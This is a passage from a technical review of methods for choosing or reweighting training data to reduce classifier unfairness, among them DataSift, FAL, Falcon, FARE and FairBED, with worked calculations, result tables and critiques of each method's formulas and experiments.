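Suppose the prediction for one suitable woman depends only on her nearest neighbour among three training examples, whose labels, from nearest to farthest, are positive, negative and positive. The calculation starts with the farthest example, which has the correct label and receives 1/3. The label changes from correct to wrong at the second example, so its value is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. The label changes back to correct at the nearest example, so its value is −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. The three values add up to 1, as they should for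 one correct prediction.

An example's contribution to women's true positive rate is the average of its values over all suitable women. Its contribution to equal opportunity is that average minus its average over suitable men, and FairShap gives more weight to training examples with a high difference. The table compares the resulting equal opportunity gaps with those from influence-based weights and from a simpler method that gives the same weight to all examples that share a group and label.

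| Data | No weights | Influence weights | One weight per cell | FairShap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, by sex | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.062 | 0.029 |
| Adult, by sex | 0.451 | 0.159 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| COMPAS, by race | 0.184 | 0.165 | 0.028 | 0.027 |

FairShap lowered accuracy by 1.3 or 1.4 percentage points in each case. On Adult and COMPAS, scoring every example separately did almost no better than using the four cell weights. For a buyer, this suggests that choosing the right cells may matter more than ranking the examples within them, though new examples could behave differently from reweighted ones.

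FairShap had a clearer advantage on German Credit, but some of the gains there should be read with caution. With age as the protected attribute, the equal opportunity gap fell from 0.224 to 0.024, and accuracy fell only from 0.704 to 0.685. However, a score that gives both labels equal importance fell from 0.524 to 0.373, which suggests the classifier was recognising far fewer cases of the rarer label. A classifier that gives nearly everyone the same prediction has almost no gap. The paper's equalized odds measure can also hide differences between groups because it averages signed differences. For example, if one group's true positive rate is 10 points higher and its false positive rate is 10 points lower, the average is zero.

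Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver suggest that FairShap could guide data acquisition, but their experiments weight or remove existing examples. *IFFair* (2025) also reweights existing data, using each example's influence on each group. *Fairness-Aware Data Valuation for Supervised Learning* (2023) combines performance and fairness into a single value, which could keep a buyer from choosing examples that improve one but greatly worsen the other. A buyer could use such a value instead of accuracy in Ghorbani and Zou's procedure for ranking new patients, but these experiments do not test that combination.

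### Bayesian data selection

The "data selection" in the title of Zhang and colleagues' work also refers to weighting existing examples. Their method, Fair-BADS, treats both the classifier's parameters θ and the example weights w as unknown and looks for plausible combinations:

p(θ, w | training data, reference data) ∝ p(θ | w, training data) × p(reference data | θ) × p(w)

The first factor favours parameters that fit the weighted training data. The second favours parameters that also fit a small reference set whose labels do not depend on group membership, and the third keeps the average weight near a chosen level. An example that conflicts with the reference set therefore tends to lose weight. Fair-BADS does this separately for each group, while pulling the groups' solutions towards a common centre. It requires a group label for every training example, so an organisation without these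 records could not use it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three sets of face photographs after deliberately corrupting labels in a way that depended on the group. The table shows results for the version of Fair-BADS that measures the distance between solutions with the Wasserstein metric, at the higher of two corruption levels. Each entry gives accuracy, then the demographic parity gap.

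| Photographs | Ordinary training | Fair-BADS |
|---|---|---|
| LFW-A | 0.821 / 0.273 | 0.859 / 0.162 |
| UTKFace | 0.770 / 0.252 | 0.787 / 0.219 |
| FairFace | 0.656 / 0.392 | 0.662 / 0.341 |

Accuracy and fairness both improved, as expected when a method gives wrong labels less weight. On LFW-A, Zhang and colleagues also replaced the reference labels with predictions from CLIP, an existing image model. Accuracy was 0.847 and the gap was 0.192, still better than with ordinary training. The experiments dealt with corrupted labels rather than a shortage of examples.

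FairBED, the method of Hedman and colleagues, is also Bayesian but chooses new examples. It penalises candidates that would reveal much about how group membership varies with the features. It therefore tends to avoid people whose group is hard to predict from their features, and sometimes favours people from just one group. The acquired data then vary less along the features that separate the groups, so a classifier trained on them can learn less about how outcomes change with those features. That tends to narrow the gap, though Hedman and colleagues describe this as a side effect that their guarantee does not cover. Accuracy could also fall if those features carry real information about who is suitable.

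## Trying batches from different parts of the pool

Adding up influence scores can badly overestimate what a batch of examples will do. It is safer to retrain the classifier with the batch included and measure the gap again. DataSift, the method of Hasan and Pradhan, does this one batch at a time and uses each result to decide which part of the pool to draw the next batch from. Like the adaptive sampler of Shekhar and colleagues, it treats selection as a bandit problem, but it chooses among clusters of similar candidates instead of demographic groups.

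The method has two forms, called DataSift and DataSift-Inf in the 2024 version of the work. DataSift fills each batch at random, while DataSift-Inf fills it with the candidates with the highest predicted influence on fairness. Hasan and Pradhan revised the work in 2026 as *Selective Data Expansion for Model Performance*, which their lab, the Responsible Data Science Lab at Purdue, lists as a paper at the EDBT database conference that year. The revision calls the random form DataSift_M and the influence form DataSift. Both keep their 2024 names below.

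### One round of DataSift

1. Before the first round, divide the pool into clusters. A Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds, found between two and seven clusters in the experiments.
2. Pick the cluster with the highest upper confidence bound, a score explained below.
3. Draw a batch of K candidates from it.
4. Retrain the classifier with the batch added and measure the fairness gap.
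5. Keep the batch if the gap has changed and its absolute value is no larger than before. Only then subtract K from the budget.
6. Update the scores of all the clusters, whether or not the batch was good enough to keep.
7. Stop when the absolute gap is below a threshold τ or the budget runs out. Otherwise start the next round.

The upper confidence bound adds a bonus for unfamiliarity to a cluster's past performance. DataSift takes it from AutoData, an earlier system for improving accuracy, which Chai, Liu and colleagues, in *Selective Data Acquisition in the Wild for Model Charging*, describe. In AutoData, the score of cluster i is

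U_i = R_i + α √(2 ln n / (n_i + 1))

where R_i is the cluster's average reward so far, n_i is the number of rewards or penalties it has received, n is the total for all clusters, and α sets the size of the bonus. Suppose α is 0.1, one cluster has seven rewards averaging 0.030, and another has two averaging 0.010. The first scores 0.030 + 0.074 = 0.104 and the second 0.010 + 0.121 = 0.131, so the system tries the second cluster, despite its poorer record.

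Hasan and Pradhan trace the first five rounds on a pool of 50 people from ACSIncome, a US survey dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000. Each batch contains two people. The first batch, from cluster 1, reduces the classifier's fairness by 1.2 percentage points, so DataSift discards it. The next three come from cluster 4 and improve fairness by 3.7, 0.4 and 1.1 points. By then cluster 4 no longer ranks first, so DataSift returns to cluster 1, where a second batch improves fairness by 0.5 points.

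The formula that Hasan and Pradhan print differs from AutoData's by putting the division inside the logarithm, as ln(n / (n_i + 1)). If a single cluster has earned all three rewards so far, its bonus requires the square root of ln(3/4), which is negative, so the result is not a real number. If four clusters gain rewards at the same pace, the bonus rises towards 0.167 when α is 0.1, instead of shrinking. The printed definition of n_i also counts only rounds in which the cluster was selected and earned a positive reward, so calculating the average reward of a cluster without a success would mean dividing by zero. A working program must handle these cases in some other way.

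### How one batch changes every cluster's score

After a batch from cluster i, DataSift gives every cluster j the reward

r_j = ΔF / (1 + |ΔBR_j|) + β Δacc / (1 + dist(i, j))

Here ΔF is the signed fairness gap after the batch minus the gap before it, and Δacc is the change in accuracy. ΔBR_j is the difference between the two groups' base rates within cluster j, and dist is the distance between the centres of the two clusters, scaled to between 0 and 1. β controls how much weight accuracy gets and is 1 in the experiments.

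The first term therefore applies a fairness gain most strongly to clusters where the groups have similar base rates, and the second applies an accuracy gain or loss most strongly to clusters similar to the one just tried.

Suppose a batch from cluster 1 moves the gap from −0.20 to −0.16 and lowers accuracy from 0.78 to 0.77. Then ΔF is +0.04 and Δacc is −0.01, and cluster 1, with a base-rate difference of −0.10, receives

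0.04 / 1.10 − 0.01 / 1 = 0.026

The table gives the rewards for three clusters, along with those that AutoData's formula would produce if it measured fairness instead of accuracy.

| Cluster | Base-rate difference | Distance from cluster 1 | DataSift reward | AutoData reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.026 | 0.040 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.035 | 0.000 |

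DataSift gives the largest reward to cluster 3, although nobody has tried a batch from it and it is as far from cluster 1 as possible. AutoData bases its rewards only on distance. A cluster whose distance d is below a limit τ (here 0.6) gets a reward of Δ × (1 − d/τ), and all others get zero.

Distance between data points is a sensible guide to which ones will improve accuracy, because data similar to examples that helped is likely to help too. Chai and colleagues illustrate their task with a model of house prices in Kolkata and candidate data from Bangalore, Mumbai and Delhi. Adding every house from the other cities moves the model's predictions far from the correct prices, while adding a few well-chosen houses brings them closer. In experiments, their methods, including one that uses a neural network to learn which data to choose, improved performance by up to 14.8 percent on tables and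 8.3 percent on images.

A fairness gain depends more on which combinations of group and label the batch contains, and two neighbouring clusters can have very different mixes. When Hasan and Pradhan set AutoData to optimize for fairness, it usually did about as well as random selection. On Adult and Credit, where positive labels are rare, it did worse than the other methods. In a separate test on ACSIncome with random batches, a reward based only on base rates improved fairness substantially but often reduced accuracy. The combined formula balanced the two better.

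The base-rate term is still a crude guide. Because it uses an absolute value, it applies the same discount whether women or men have the higher base rate. Yet a cluster where women have the higher rate is likely to contain more of the examples needed for demographic parity, which are women with favourable labels and men with unfavourable ones. The term also reduces penalties for clusters with unequal base rates, so a failure counts most against a cluster with equal ones. If a batch had moved the gap by −0.04 with no change in accuracy, cluster 3, where the base rates are equal, would lose 0.040, while cluster 2 would lose only 0.031.

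A more serious error occurs once the gap changes sign. Suppose the classifier now favours the protected group by 0.03. If a batch reduces the gap to +0.01, DataSift keeps it, but ΔF is −0.02, so every cluster receives a fairness penalty. If a batch widens the gap to +0.06, DataSift rejects it but still gives every cluster a reward. The rule for keeping batches still protects the training data, but the scores steer the search in the wrong direction. Replacing ΔF with the fall in the absolute gap would correct this.

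The error could matter from the first round in one experiment, where a neural network initially favoured the protected group. After one batch it favoured the other group, and Hasan and Pradhan report that later batches brought the bias close to zero. Their program may use absolute values even though the printed formula doesn't, or the rule for keeping batches may have been enough to reduce the bias despite the error.

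### Filling batches by predicted influence

Even the right cluster can supply an unhelpful batch. An early poster on the method, *Data Acquisition to Improve Machine Learning Fairness through Multi-Armed Bandit*, reports that the clusters on the Adult dataset were very unequal in size, and that the bandit drew only from the largest one and did little better than random choice. The poster also cites steady improvement as an advantage of the bandit, but the method guarantees this by discarding any batch that widens the fairness gap.

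Large random batches also differ little from one another. In the 2026 experiments, an Adult batch contains about 600 people. Women with a favourable label make up about 3.6 percent of the data, so a random batch from the whole pool would contain around 22 of them, and 95 percent of batches would contain between 13 and 31. With a range this narrow, discarding the worse batches cannot help much.

DataSift-Inf therefore changes how the batch is filled:

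1. Calculate the influence of every existing training example on the fairness gap, using the first-order formula from the previous section.
2. Fit a regression that predicts this influence from an example's features.
3. Apply the regression to the pool and sort each cluster from highest predicted influence to lowest.
4. Whenever the bandit picks a cluster, take the K candidates at the top of its list.

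The regression saves computation, but it may lose important information. An example's influence depends heavily on its label. In the earlier logistic regression example, a positive B example narrowed the gap and a negative one widened it. Hasan and Pradhan describe a regression on features and call the pool unlabelled at this step. If the regression does not include the label, it must give both examples the same score, and it can learn only the average influence for each kind of person. That average is zero wherever the classifier's probabilities match the labels in the training data. Including the label would make the ranking much more informative, and the buyer needs the labels anyway to retrain the classifier on the batch.

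The algorithm also sorts the clusters only once, before it acquires any data, so the scores are still based on the original classifier after several batches have changed it. It removes a batch from its cluster's list only if it keeps the batch. If the bandit returned to a cluster after a rejection, the same K candidates would still be at the top. Hasan and Pradhan's estimate of the running time allows at most N/K retrainings for a pool of N, which would require the algorithm to set rejected batches aside.

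### Results on six datasets

The experiments use Adult, Credit and four datasets from the American Community Survey, which cover income, employment, public health insurance and moving house. The protected attribute is sex, race or, for Credit, being under 35. The Credit task is to predict serious payment delays, so equal rates of positive predictions there presumably mean equal rates of unfavourable predictions.

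The revision divides the data into a training set, validation set, test set and pool in the ratio 1 : 2 : 2 : 10, instead of the 1 : 4 : 15 used in 2024. It bases all decisions on the validation set, so the test set is used only for the final measurement. The budget is still 20 percent of the pool, and the target is an absolute gap below 0.01. In the revision, each batch is a tenth of the budget, or 2 percent of the pool.

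With logistic regression, DataSift-Inf reached the demographic parity target on all six datasets. The table shows how much of the pool three methods needed on the datasets where Hasan and Pradhan compare them directly.

| Data | DataSift | Influence alone | DataSift-Inf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | Not reached | Overshot | 6% |
| ACSIncome, by sex | Not reached | 12% | 4% |
| ACSEmployment, by race | Not reached | Not reached | 8% |

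DataSift, which draws its batches at random, was only marginally better than random selection on Adult and ACSEmployment. The bandit and the rule for keeping batches therefore contribute little unless the batches are filled by a better method than random sampling.

Random selection, entropy sampling and AutoData all used the full budget without reaching the target. Slice Tuner, with one slice for each combination of group and label, did too. It reduced the training loss but generally did not narrow the gap, except on Credit, where it happened to acquire more positive examples from the protected group. Its goal of low and similar losses across slices does not guarantee demographic parity.

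Ranking by influence alone failed in a different way. On Adult, it kept adding similar examples, largely from the protected group, until the classifier favoured that group. Stopping within the first 2 percent of the pool would have narrowed the gap but reduced accuracy by 13 percent. On ACSIncome, it reached the target, but accuracy fell by nearly 23 percent.

The 2024 version gives these accuracies for logistic regression on ACSIncome:

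| Initial | Random | DataSift | Influence alone | DataSift-Inf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

A classifier with an accuracy of 0.56 is wrong about 44 people in 100. It has closed the gap mainly by making new mistakes, which few organisations would accept. With DataSift-Inf, accuracy is three points lower than with random selection.

In the revision, the initial classifier was weaker, with an accuracy of 0.70. DataSift-Inf raised accuracy to 0.77, and random selection raised it to 0.78. DataSift-Inf matched random selection on Adult and Credit and was one or two points behind on the other three datasets. Random selection used the whole budget, while DataSift-Inf stopped after a fraction of it, so part of the difference may reflect the smaller amount of data.

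The method also worked for other fairness measures. For equal opportunity, DataSift-Inf reached the target with 4 to 8 percent of the pool. For predictive parity, four of the six initial classifiers already met the target, which left only two datasets to test.

On ACSIncome, batches of up to 30 percent of the budget gave similar final gaps. With batches of half the budget, DataSift-Inf also overshot, because it could make only two purchases and could not correct the first. Raising β, the weight on accuracy in the reward, made the final classifier more accurate but less fair. How the pool was divided mainly affected speed. Clustering reached the target in two rounds, division by group and label in three, and division by US state in eight. The four largest states had such similar data that switching between them provided little new information.

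### How far the experiments support the method

Because the pool is much larger than the training set, a budget of 20 percent of the pool is three times the size of the training set with the 2024 ratio, and twice its size in the revision. A single batch of 2 percent of the pool increases the training data by a fifth, which is all the hiring firm in Hasan and Pradhan's illustration can afford. Every result in the table above took at least two batches, and on ACSEmployment, DataSift-Inf needed 80 percent more training data. These results are therefore of little use to an owner who can afford only 5 percent more data.

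The starting point also makes improvement easier. Hasan and Pradhan sampled the training set to produce a biased classifier, but drew the test data and the pool at random. Any large purchase from the pool therefore dilutes the bias. Suppose women's base rate is 30 points below men's in the training set and 10 points below in the pool, with the same mix of groups in both. Randomly buying twice as many records as the training set contains would reduce the difference in the combined data to (30 + 2 × 10) / 3, or about 17 points. Buying three times as many would reduce it to 15 points.

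This helps every method, so it does not explain why DataSift-Inf did better than random selection. Dilution alone does not solve the problem either, since adding the entire pool failed to reach the target in every case. But because dilution helps, a buyer whose pool has the same bias as the training data should expect less improvement. The revision includes tests with altered pools, in which women made up 30 or 80 percent, or everyone was on one side of age 50. DataSift-Inf still reached the target, after three to six rounds instead of two. These tests changed who was in the pool, but none created a pool with the bias deliberately introduced into the training set.

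The runs are too short to show how much the bandit contributes. DataSift-Inf needed two kept batches on ACSIncome, three on Adult and four on ACSEmployment. All the clusters start with a score of zero, so the first choice is arbitrary, and in a run of two batches the upper confidence bound affects only one choice. The comparison with influence alone doesn't isolate the bandit's effect either, because that method also seems to keep every batch and does not stop when the gap reaches zero. A better comparison would be with a method that takes the top-ranked candidates from each cluster in turn and uses the same rules as DataSift-Inf for keeping batches and stopping. If that method did as well, a buyer could leave out the reward formula.

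Rejected batches do not count towards the budget, although the owner needs their labels to test them. In the 50-person example, a full run reduced the gap by 60 percent, but it lasts 25 rounds with two people each, enough to examine the entire pool. On Adult, three kept batches contain about 1,800 people. If the search rejected five others on the way, the owner would have used about 4,800 labels. At $2 a label, the owner would pay an annotator $9,600, but only $3,600 would count towards the budget. There is no extra labelling cost when the owner already holds the labelled pool, as in the experiments, but one might then ask why the owner wants to limit additions at all. Hasan and Pradhan mention computing costs, but retraining once per batch also uses computing. They leave including acquisition costs in the reward to future work.

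## Choosing points whose labels are not yet known

DataSift can test a batch and discard it because the owner already has the labels. In active learning, the buyer pays for each label before seeing it. The buyer can see that a candidate is a woman, for example, but not whether her label is one that would narrow the fairness gap or widen it.

In the TravelTime data, for example, women with positive labels are one of the target cells for demographic parity, but 86 percent of the women in the pool have negative labels. A buyer who labelled women at random would pay for about seven labels to find one woman with a positive label. Letting the classifier guess the labels does not solve the problem because, as Tae and colleagues point out, its guesses are least reliable for the uncertain cases it could learn most from.

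In the 20-candidate pool from the earlier hiring example, the employer's chance of closing the gap of 0.50 depends heavily on whether it adds negatives to the training data. To close the gap, it has to add at least three more positives than negatives from B-high, the highly qualified applicants in the protected group. The pool has ten B-high candidates, of whom four are positive. If the employer labels them one at a time in random order, adds each one to the training data and stops if the gap closes, it has a 1 in 21 chance of success. If it adds only the positives, still labeling in random order, it always succeeds, after 6.6 labels on average.

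### Averaging over the possible labels

Anahideh, Asudeh and Thirumuruganathan (2021), in *Fair Active Learning*, deal with the missing label by considering every value it could take. Their method, FAL, retrains the classifier once with the candidate labelled positive and once with the candidate labelled negative. It measures the absolute gap each time and weights the results by the current classifier's probabilities:

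expected gap = P(positive) × gap if positive + P(negative) × gap if negative

It then combines the expected improvement with entropy, the measure of uncertainty described earlier:

score = α × entropy + (1 − α) × (current gap − expected gap)

Suppose the employer has already added two positives, so B-high has six positives and six negatives, and the tie still means rejection. The next B-high candidate has a 0.5 probability of being positive, which gives an entropy of 1. A positive label would close the gap and a negative one would leave it at 0.50, so the expected reduction in the gap is 0.25. With α = 0.6, the candidate's score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70. An A-high candidate has an entropy of 0.81 and cannot change the gap, so its score is 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.49. FAL therefore requests the B-high label. In practice, FAL first rescales both terms to run from 0 to 1 across the pool.

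Before those two purchases, however, no single example could change a decision, so the expected improvement was zero for every candidate and entropy alone determined the ranking.

The fairness term can also be zero when every example has an effect, for the same reason that expected influence cancels. In the earlier logistic regression model, where group B has 20 examples and a predicted rate of 0.30, the term is zero for every candidate, so FAL becomes ordinary uncertainty sampling. In practice, the cancellation is not exact because FAL measures yes-or-no decisions, usually with many features, but the remaining signal may be weak.

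The calculation is also expensive, because each candidate requires two retrainings for every label bought. Anahideh and colleagues' COMPAS pool has about 3,500 people, so buying 200 labels would take nearly 1.4 million retrainings. A version called FAL Nested first shortlists the candidates with the highest entropy. With a shortlist of 64, the total falls to 25,600. Another version, Nested-Append, also adds a second copy of any example whose label turned out to reduce unfairness. (The printed condition has its sign reversed and would copy the examples that increase unfairness.)

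For linear models, Anahideh and colleagues offer a shortcut that needs no trial retraining. The covariance between a person's group and score is the sum of each feature's weight times its covariance with the group. If job grade has a weight of 2 and a covariance of 0.10 with the group, and experience has a weight of 1 and a covariance of 0.02, job grade contributes 0.20 of the total of 0.22. The shortcut favours candidates who are likely to weaken the link between job grade and the label in the training data, so that the next classifier relies on job grade less. It is orders of magnitude faster than FAL but reduces unfairness less.

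Anahideh and colleagues tested FAL on COMPAS by race and Adult by sex, starting with six labels and acquiring up to 200. Over 30 random splits, FAL produced fairer classifiers than entropy sampling at similar accuracy, and Nested-Append did best. FAL did less well in Tae and colleagues' later comparison. On their skewed data, 4,000 labels chosen by FAL widened the demographic parity gap on TravelTime from 0.79 to 0.84 and narrowed it on Employ only from 0.75 to 0.73.

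Unlike demographic parity, equal opportunity can't be measured on unlabelled people, because it depends on whose true label is positive. Anahideh and colleagues therefore label a random subset first, which in practice would use part of the budget.

In *Fair active learning*, a study of labelling in insurance, Elie, Hillairet and colleagues (2021) avoid retraining the classifier for each candidate. They correct its scores so that both groups receive each prediction at the same rate, then measure uncertainty on the corrected scores. If the correction lowers the women's cut-off to 0.4, a woman with a probability of 0.4 becomes one of the most uncertain candidates.

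In Elie and colleagues' artificial data, entropy sampling raised accuracy from 0.866 to 0.903 compared with random labelling, but it also raised unfairness from 0.77 to 0.95, which shows why they wanted a correction. Most of that unfairness comes from the labels, which are so closely tied to group that a perfect classifier would score about 0.80 on the same measure. They also find that corrected predictions satisfy demographic parity whichever examples the buyer labels. The selection therefore matters mainly for accuracy if an organisation is allowed to correct predictions by group.

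### Falcon: setting unwanted labels aside

Falcon, Tae and colleagues' method, also requests labels without knowing them, but trains only on the ones that fall in a target cell. This changes the expected effect of a purchase. Let p be the classifier's probability that a candidate has the wanted label. In logistic regression, a wanted label shifts the classifier in the helpful direction by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and an unwanted label shifts it the other way by an amount proportional to p. If the probabilities are correct and the buyer uses every label, the average effect is

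p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0

If the buyer sets unwanted labels aside, only the first term remains. In the model with 20 B examples, each requested label then has a 30 percent chance of narrowing the gap by 3.3 points, so it narrows the gap by about one point on average.

In this formula, a candidate with a low p would be more useful for training if it had the wanted label, but it probably doesn't. Tae and colleagues call r = 1 − p the level of risk. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 at r = 0.5 and 0.21 at r = 0.3 or 0.7, so the choice of r should matter little when the probabilities are correct. But they are often wrong, and Tae and colleagues found that the best level varied between datasets and could change as the training data grew.

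Each round of Falcon has six steps:

1. Train the classifier and measure the fairness gap on the validation set.
2. Work out the target cells from the direction of the gap.
3. Let a bandit choose a target cell and a risk level between 0.3 and 0.7.
4. In that cell's group, request labels for the candidates whose p is closest to 1 − r.
5. Add those with the wanted label to the training data and postpone the others, which remain available for later use.
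6. Retrain, and give the bandit a reward based on the improvement in validation fairness.

Falcon's postponing step applies only to some fairness measures. For predictive parity and equal error rates, a point from the target group is useful whichever label it has, so Falcon postpones nothing and performs much like entropy sampling.

The bandit is EXP3, an algorithm that makes no assumption about how rewards behave over time. Here every purchase changes the classifier, and so changes what the next purchase is worth. EXP3 gives each of K options a weight w, initially 1, and chooses option i with probability

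q_i = (1 − γ) w_i / Σw + γ/K

The second term gives every option some chance of being chosen. After a reward between 0 and 1, EXP3 multiplies the chosen option's weight by exp(γ × reward / (K q_i)). Dividing by q_i compensates for some options being chosen less often.

With five risk levels and γ = 0.5, each level starts with a probability of 20 percent. If choosing r = 0.5 gives a reward of 0.6, its weight rises to exp(0.3) ≈ 1.35. Falcon also applies half the reward to the neighbouring levels, raising their weights to 1.16. The probabilities then become 22 percent for r = 0.5, 20 percent for each neighbour and 19 percent for each of the two outer levels.

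EXP3 guarantees that its expected total reward after T rounds falls short of the best single option's by at most on the order of √(K T ln K), where K is the number of options. For 400 rounds and five options, this is 57 before the constant factor, out of a maximum possible reward of 400, so many rounds could still be wasted.

To protect accuracy, Falcon runs its fairness procedure with probability λ in each round and otherwise uses entropy sampling, a standard active learning method.

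### What Falcon's advantage measures

Tae and colleagues tested Falcon with 4,000 labels on three survey datasets and 200 on COMPAS. The protected attribute was sex for TravelTime and COMPAS, disability for Employ and race for Income. They report that Falcon's best fairness score is 1.8 to 4.5 times the second-best method's. The score is one minus the gap, so it cannot exceed 1. If a rival left a gap of 0.10, its score would be 0.90, and even a perfectly fair classifier would score only 1.11 times as much. Falcon's ratios are large because its rivals scored between 0.19 and 0.45. (The printed scores give a maximum ratio of 4.7, slightly more than the claim.)

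The gaps themselves are easier to interpret. The table converts the scores to gaps, with each method at its fairest setting.

| Data and measure | At the start | Best earlier method | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelTime, demographic parity | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| TravelTime, equal opportunity | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Employ, demographic parity | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Employ, equal opportunity | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
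| Income, demographic parity | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Income, equal opportunity | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| COMPAS, demographic parity | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| COMPAS, equal opportunity | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Falcon narrowed the gap much more than competing methods did, but a gap of 0.36 or 0.38 is still very large. Its fairest settings also lowered accuracy by up to 12 percentage points.

Most of the improvement comes from postponing. A simple version that always used r = 0.5 produced the TravelTime gap of 0.11 reported earlier, and the bandit reduced that gap to 0.03. For equal opportunity on TravelTime and for both measures on Employ, the bandit reduced the gap by at most another 0.03. When Tae and colleagues added postponing to FAL, its demographic parity gap on TravelTime fell from 0.84 to 0.04, almost matching Falcon's. On Employ it fell to 0.50, but Falcon's gap was still smaller.

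The choice of target cell also mattered more than the risk level. On both TravelTime and Employ, the worst risk level in the better cell beat the best level in the other. Falcon was also faster than FAL, taking 126 seconds on TravelTime compared with 1,420, because it retrains only once per batch.

Postponing wastes labels. The simple version set aside about 2,900 of the 4,000 TravelTime labels, so it paid for 3.6 labels for each one it used. At $2 a label, each example added to the training data would cost about $7.30. The budget also leaves out the validation set, which has 294 labelled people on COMPAS, more than the 200 labels Falcon buys.

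Postponing also makes the training data less representative. If the buyer keeps women's positive labels and discards their negative ones, the classifier will overestimate how many women are positive, which is partly how the gap closes. Copying the positive examples of women already in the training data, or using a separate cut-off for each group, would have a similar effect without any purchase. Tae and colleagues compare Falcon only with other ways of choosing labels, so their results don't show how much the new labels add to these cheaper remedies.

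### When the buyer can afford only a few hundred labels

In *Fair Active Learning in Low-Data Regimes*, Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier methods depend on labels the buyer may not have. They write that FAL assumed 2,000 existing labels in its Adult experiments and that two other methods assumed 3,000 and 15,000. The FAL figure conflicts with Anahideh and colleagues' description, in which each run starts with six labels. Camilleri and colleagues also object that the earlier methods trade fairness against accuracy without ensuring that the final gap is below any chosen limit.

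Their own method, FARE, aims for the most accurate classifier whose gap stays below a limit such as 0.10. Fairness comes from a constraint during training, and the purchased labels serve to improve accuracy and to measure the gap. After an initial random batch, each round works as follows:

1. Make ten copies of the labelled data and flip each label with a probability of 10 percent.
2. Train a classifier on each copy, subject to the fairness constraint.
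3. Draw half of the next batch mainly from candidates on whom these classifiers disagree.
4. Draw the other half equally from the two groups, so that the smaller group has enough labels for measuring the gap.
5. Request the labels and weight the examples to correct for the uneven sampling.

The equal draw in step 4 matters when one group is rare. On artificial data with a large imbalance, FARE's equal opportunity gap was 0.095 with this step and 0.123 without it. Meeting the limit greatly reduced accuracy on this data. FARE was 59 percent accurate, while FAL was 90 percent accurate but left a gap of 0.40.

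Camilleri and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in measuring equalized odds. For n randomly chosen examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|true gap − measured gap| ≤ 8√(2 ln(2/δ)) / (s√n) + a term of order 1/n

where s is the share of examples in the smallest group-label cell. The bound gives a good reason to sample the smaller group, but it is far too loose to certify a classifier. With 400 labels, δ = 0.05 and s = 0.10, the first term is about 11, while a gap can never exceed 1. The bound also has no term for the number of classifiers considered, so it applies to a classifier fixed in advance, and FARE chooses its classifier using the same labels.

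In practice, FARE subtracts 1/√n from the limit on the gap, where n is the number of labels. With a limit of 0.10 and 400 labels, it trains the classifier to a measured gap of at most 0.05. With the same limit and 100 labels, it allows no measured gap. In a test on Drug, a dataset about drug use, FARE met its target only with this margin.

The table compares FARE with random labelling followed by the same constrained training, and with FAL. Each entry gives accuracy and then the equal opportunity gap, both averaged over 100 runs with a limit of 0.10.

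| Data | FARE | Random labels, constrained training | FAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.831 / 0.098 | 0.825 / 0.100 | 0.832 / 0.144 |
| Bank | 0.815 / 0.042 | 0.813 / 0.047 | 0.813 / 0.047 |
| German Credit | 0.668 / 0.097 | 0.666 / 0.104 | 0.672 / 0.124 |
| Adult | 0.836 / 0.065 | 0.831 / 0.068 | 0.832 / 0.102 |
| COMPAS | 0.643 / 0.088 | 0.646 / 0.099 | 0.666 / 0.304 |
| Crime | 0.959 / 0.055 | 0.950 / 0.074 | 0.955 / 0.066 |

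Random labelling did nearly as well as FARE, so most of the fairness comes from the constraint. Active selection raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, though on Drug, Adult and Crime random labelling needed 1.4 to 2 times as many labels to reach the same accuracy. FAL trained without the constraint, so its larger gaps don't show that it chose worse points to label. Training a constrained classifier on the points FAL chose would have separated the effect of selection from that of the constraint.

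Anahideh and colleagues had instead found that constrained training did not improve fairness when the points to label were chosen at random. They used a different constraint method, without FARE's safety margin, and measured demographic parity instead of equal opportunity. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

A mean gap within the limit can also include many runs that exceed it. On Drug, FARE's mean gap is 0.098 with a standard error of 0.006 over 100 runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.06, so many runs must have exceeded the limit of 0.10. Because a buyer gets only one run, the share of runs that stay within the limit would be a better test than the mean.

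### FairBED: avoiding a link between outcome and group

FAL, Falcon and FARE require each candidate's group before its label is bought. Fair Influential Sampling requires groups only for the validation set. Hedman and colleagues' FairBED doesn't require groups for the candidates or the validation set, so it suits a survey that records each person's group along with their answer.

FairBED starts from an imagined fair world in which the outcome has nothing to do with group membership. Data count as fair if they give an analyst no reason to believe otherwise. The buyer cannot change anyone's outcome but can choose whose outcomes to observe, so FairBED scores a possible purchase by

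information gained about the outcome − β × increase in coupling

Coupling is the conditional mutual information between outcome and group. It measures how much learning one would reduce uncertainty about the other when the person's features are already known.

Suppose all applicants have the same features, and a model treats outcome and group as independent, each with even odds. After a purchase, the model assigns probability 0.3 to each of "man, favourable" and "woman, unfavourable", and 0.2 to each of the other two combinations. Coupling rises from 0 to 0.029 bits. If the purchase also provides 0.050 bits about the outcome, its score is 0.050 − 0.029β, which is 0.021 with β = 1 and −0.24 with β = 10. Buying nothing scores zero, so with β = 10 the buyer should stop.

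One variant penalises information about the group itself instead of coupling, and another penalises both. They are meant for data that other people will reuse, perhaps to infer someone's group.

If coupling is zero, the best prediction for a person with given features is the same whether or not the predictor knows the person's group. This is a form of individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar treatment. It does not ensure demographic parity, because the features can differ between groups.

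Hedman and colleagues tested the method on an artificial population, the census income data and the student graduation data, acquiring 200 labels for the first and 400 for the other two. In the table, EPIG is FairBED without a penalty. Each entry lists accuracy, reliance on group (how much predictions change on average when only the recorded group changes) and the demographic parity gap, in that order.

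| Method | Artificial | Census | Graduation |
|---|---|---|---|
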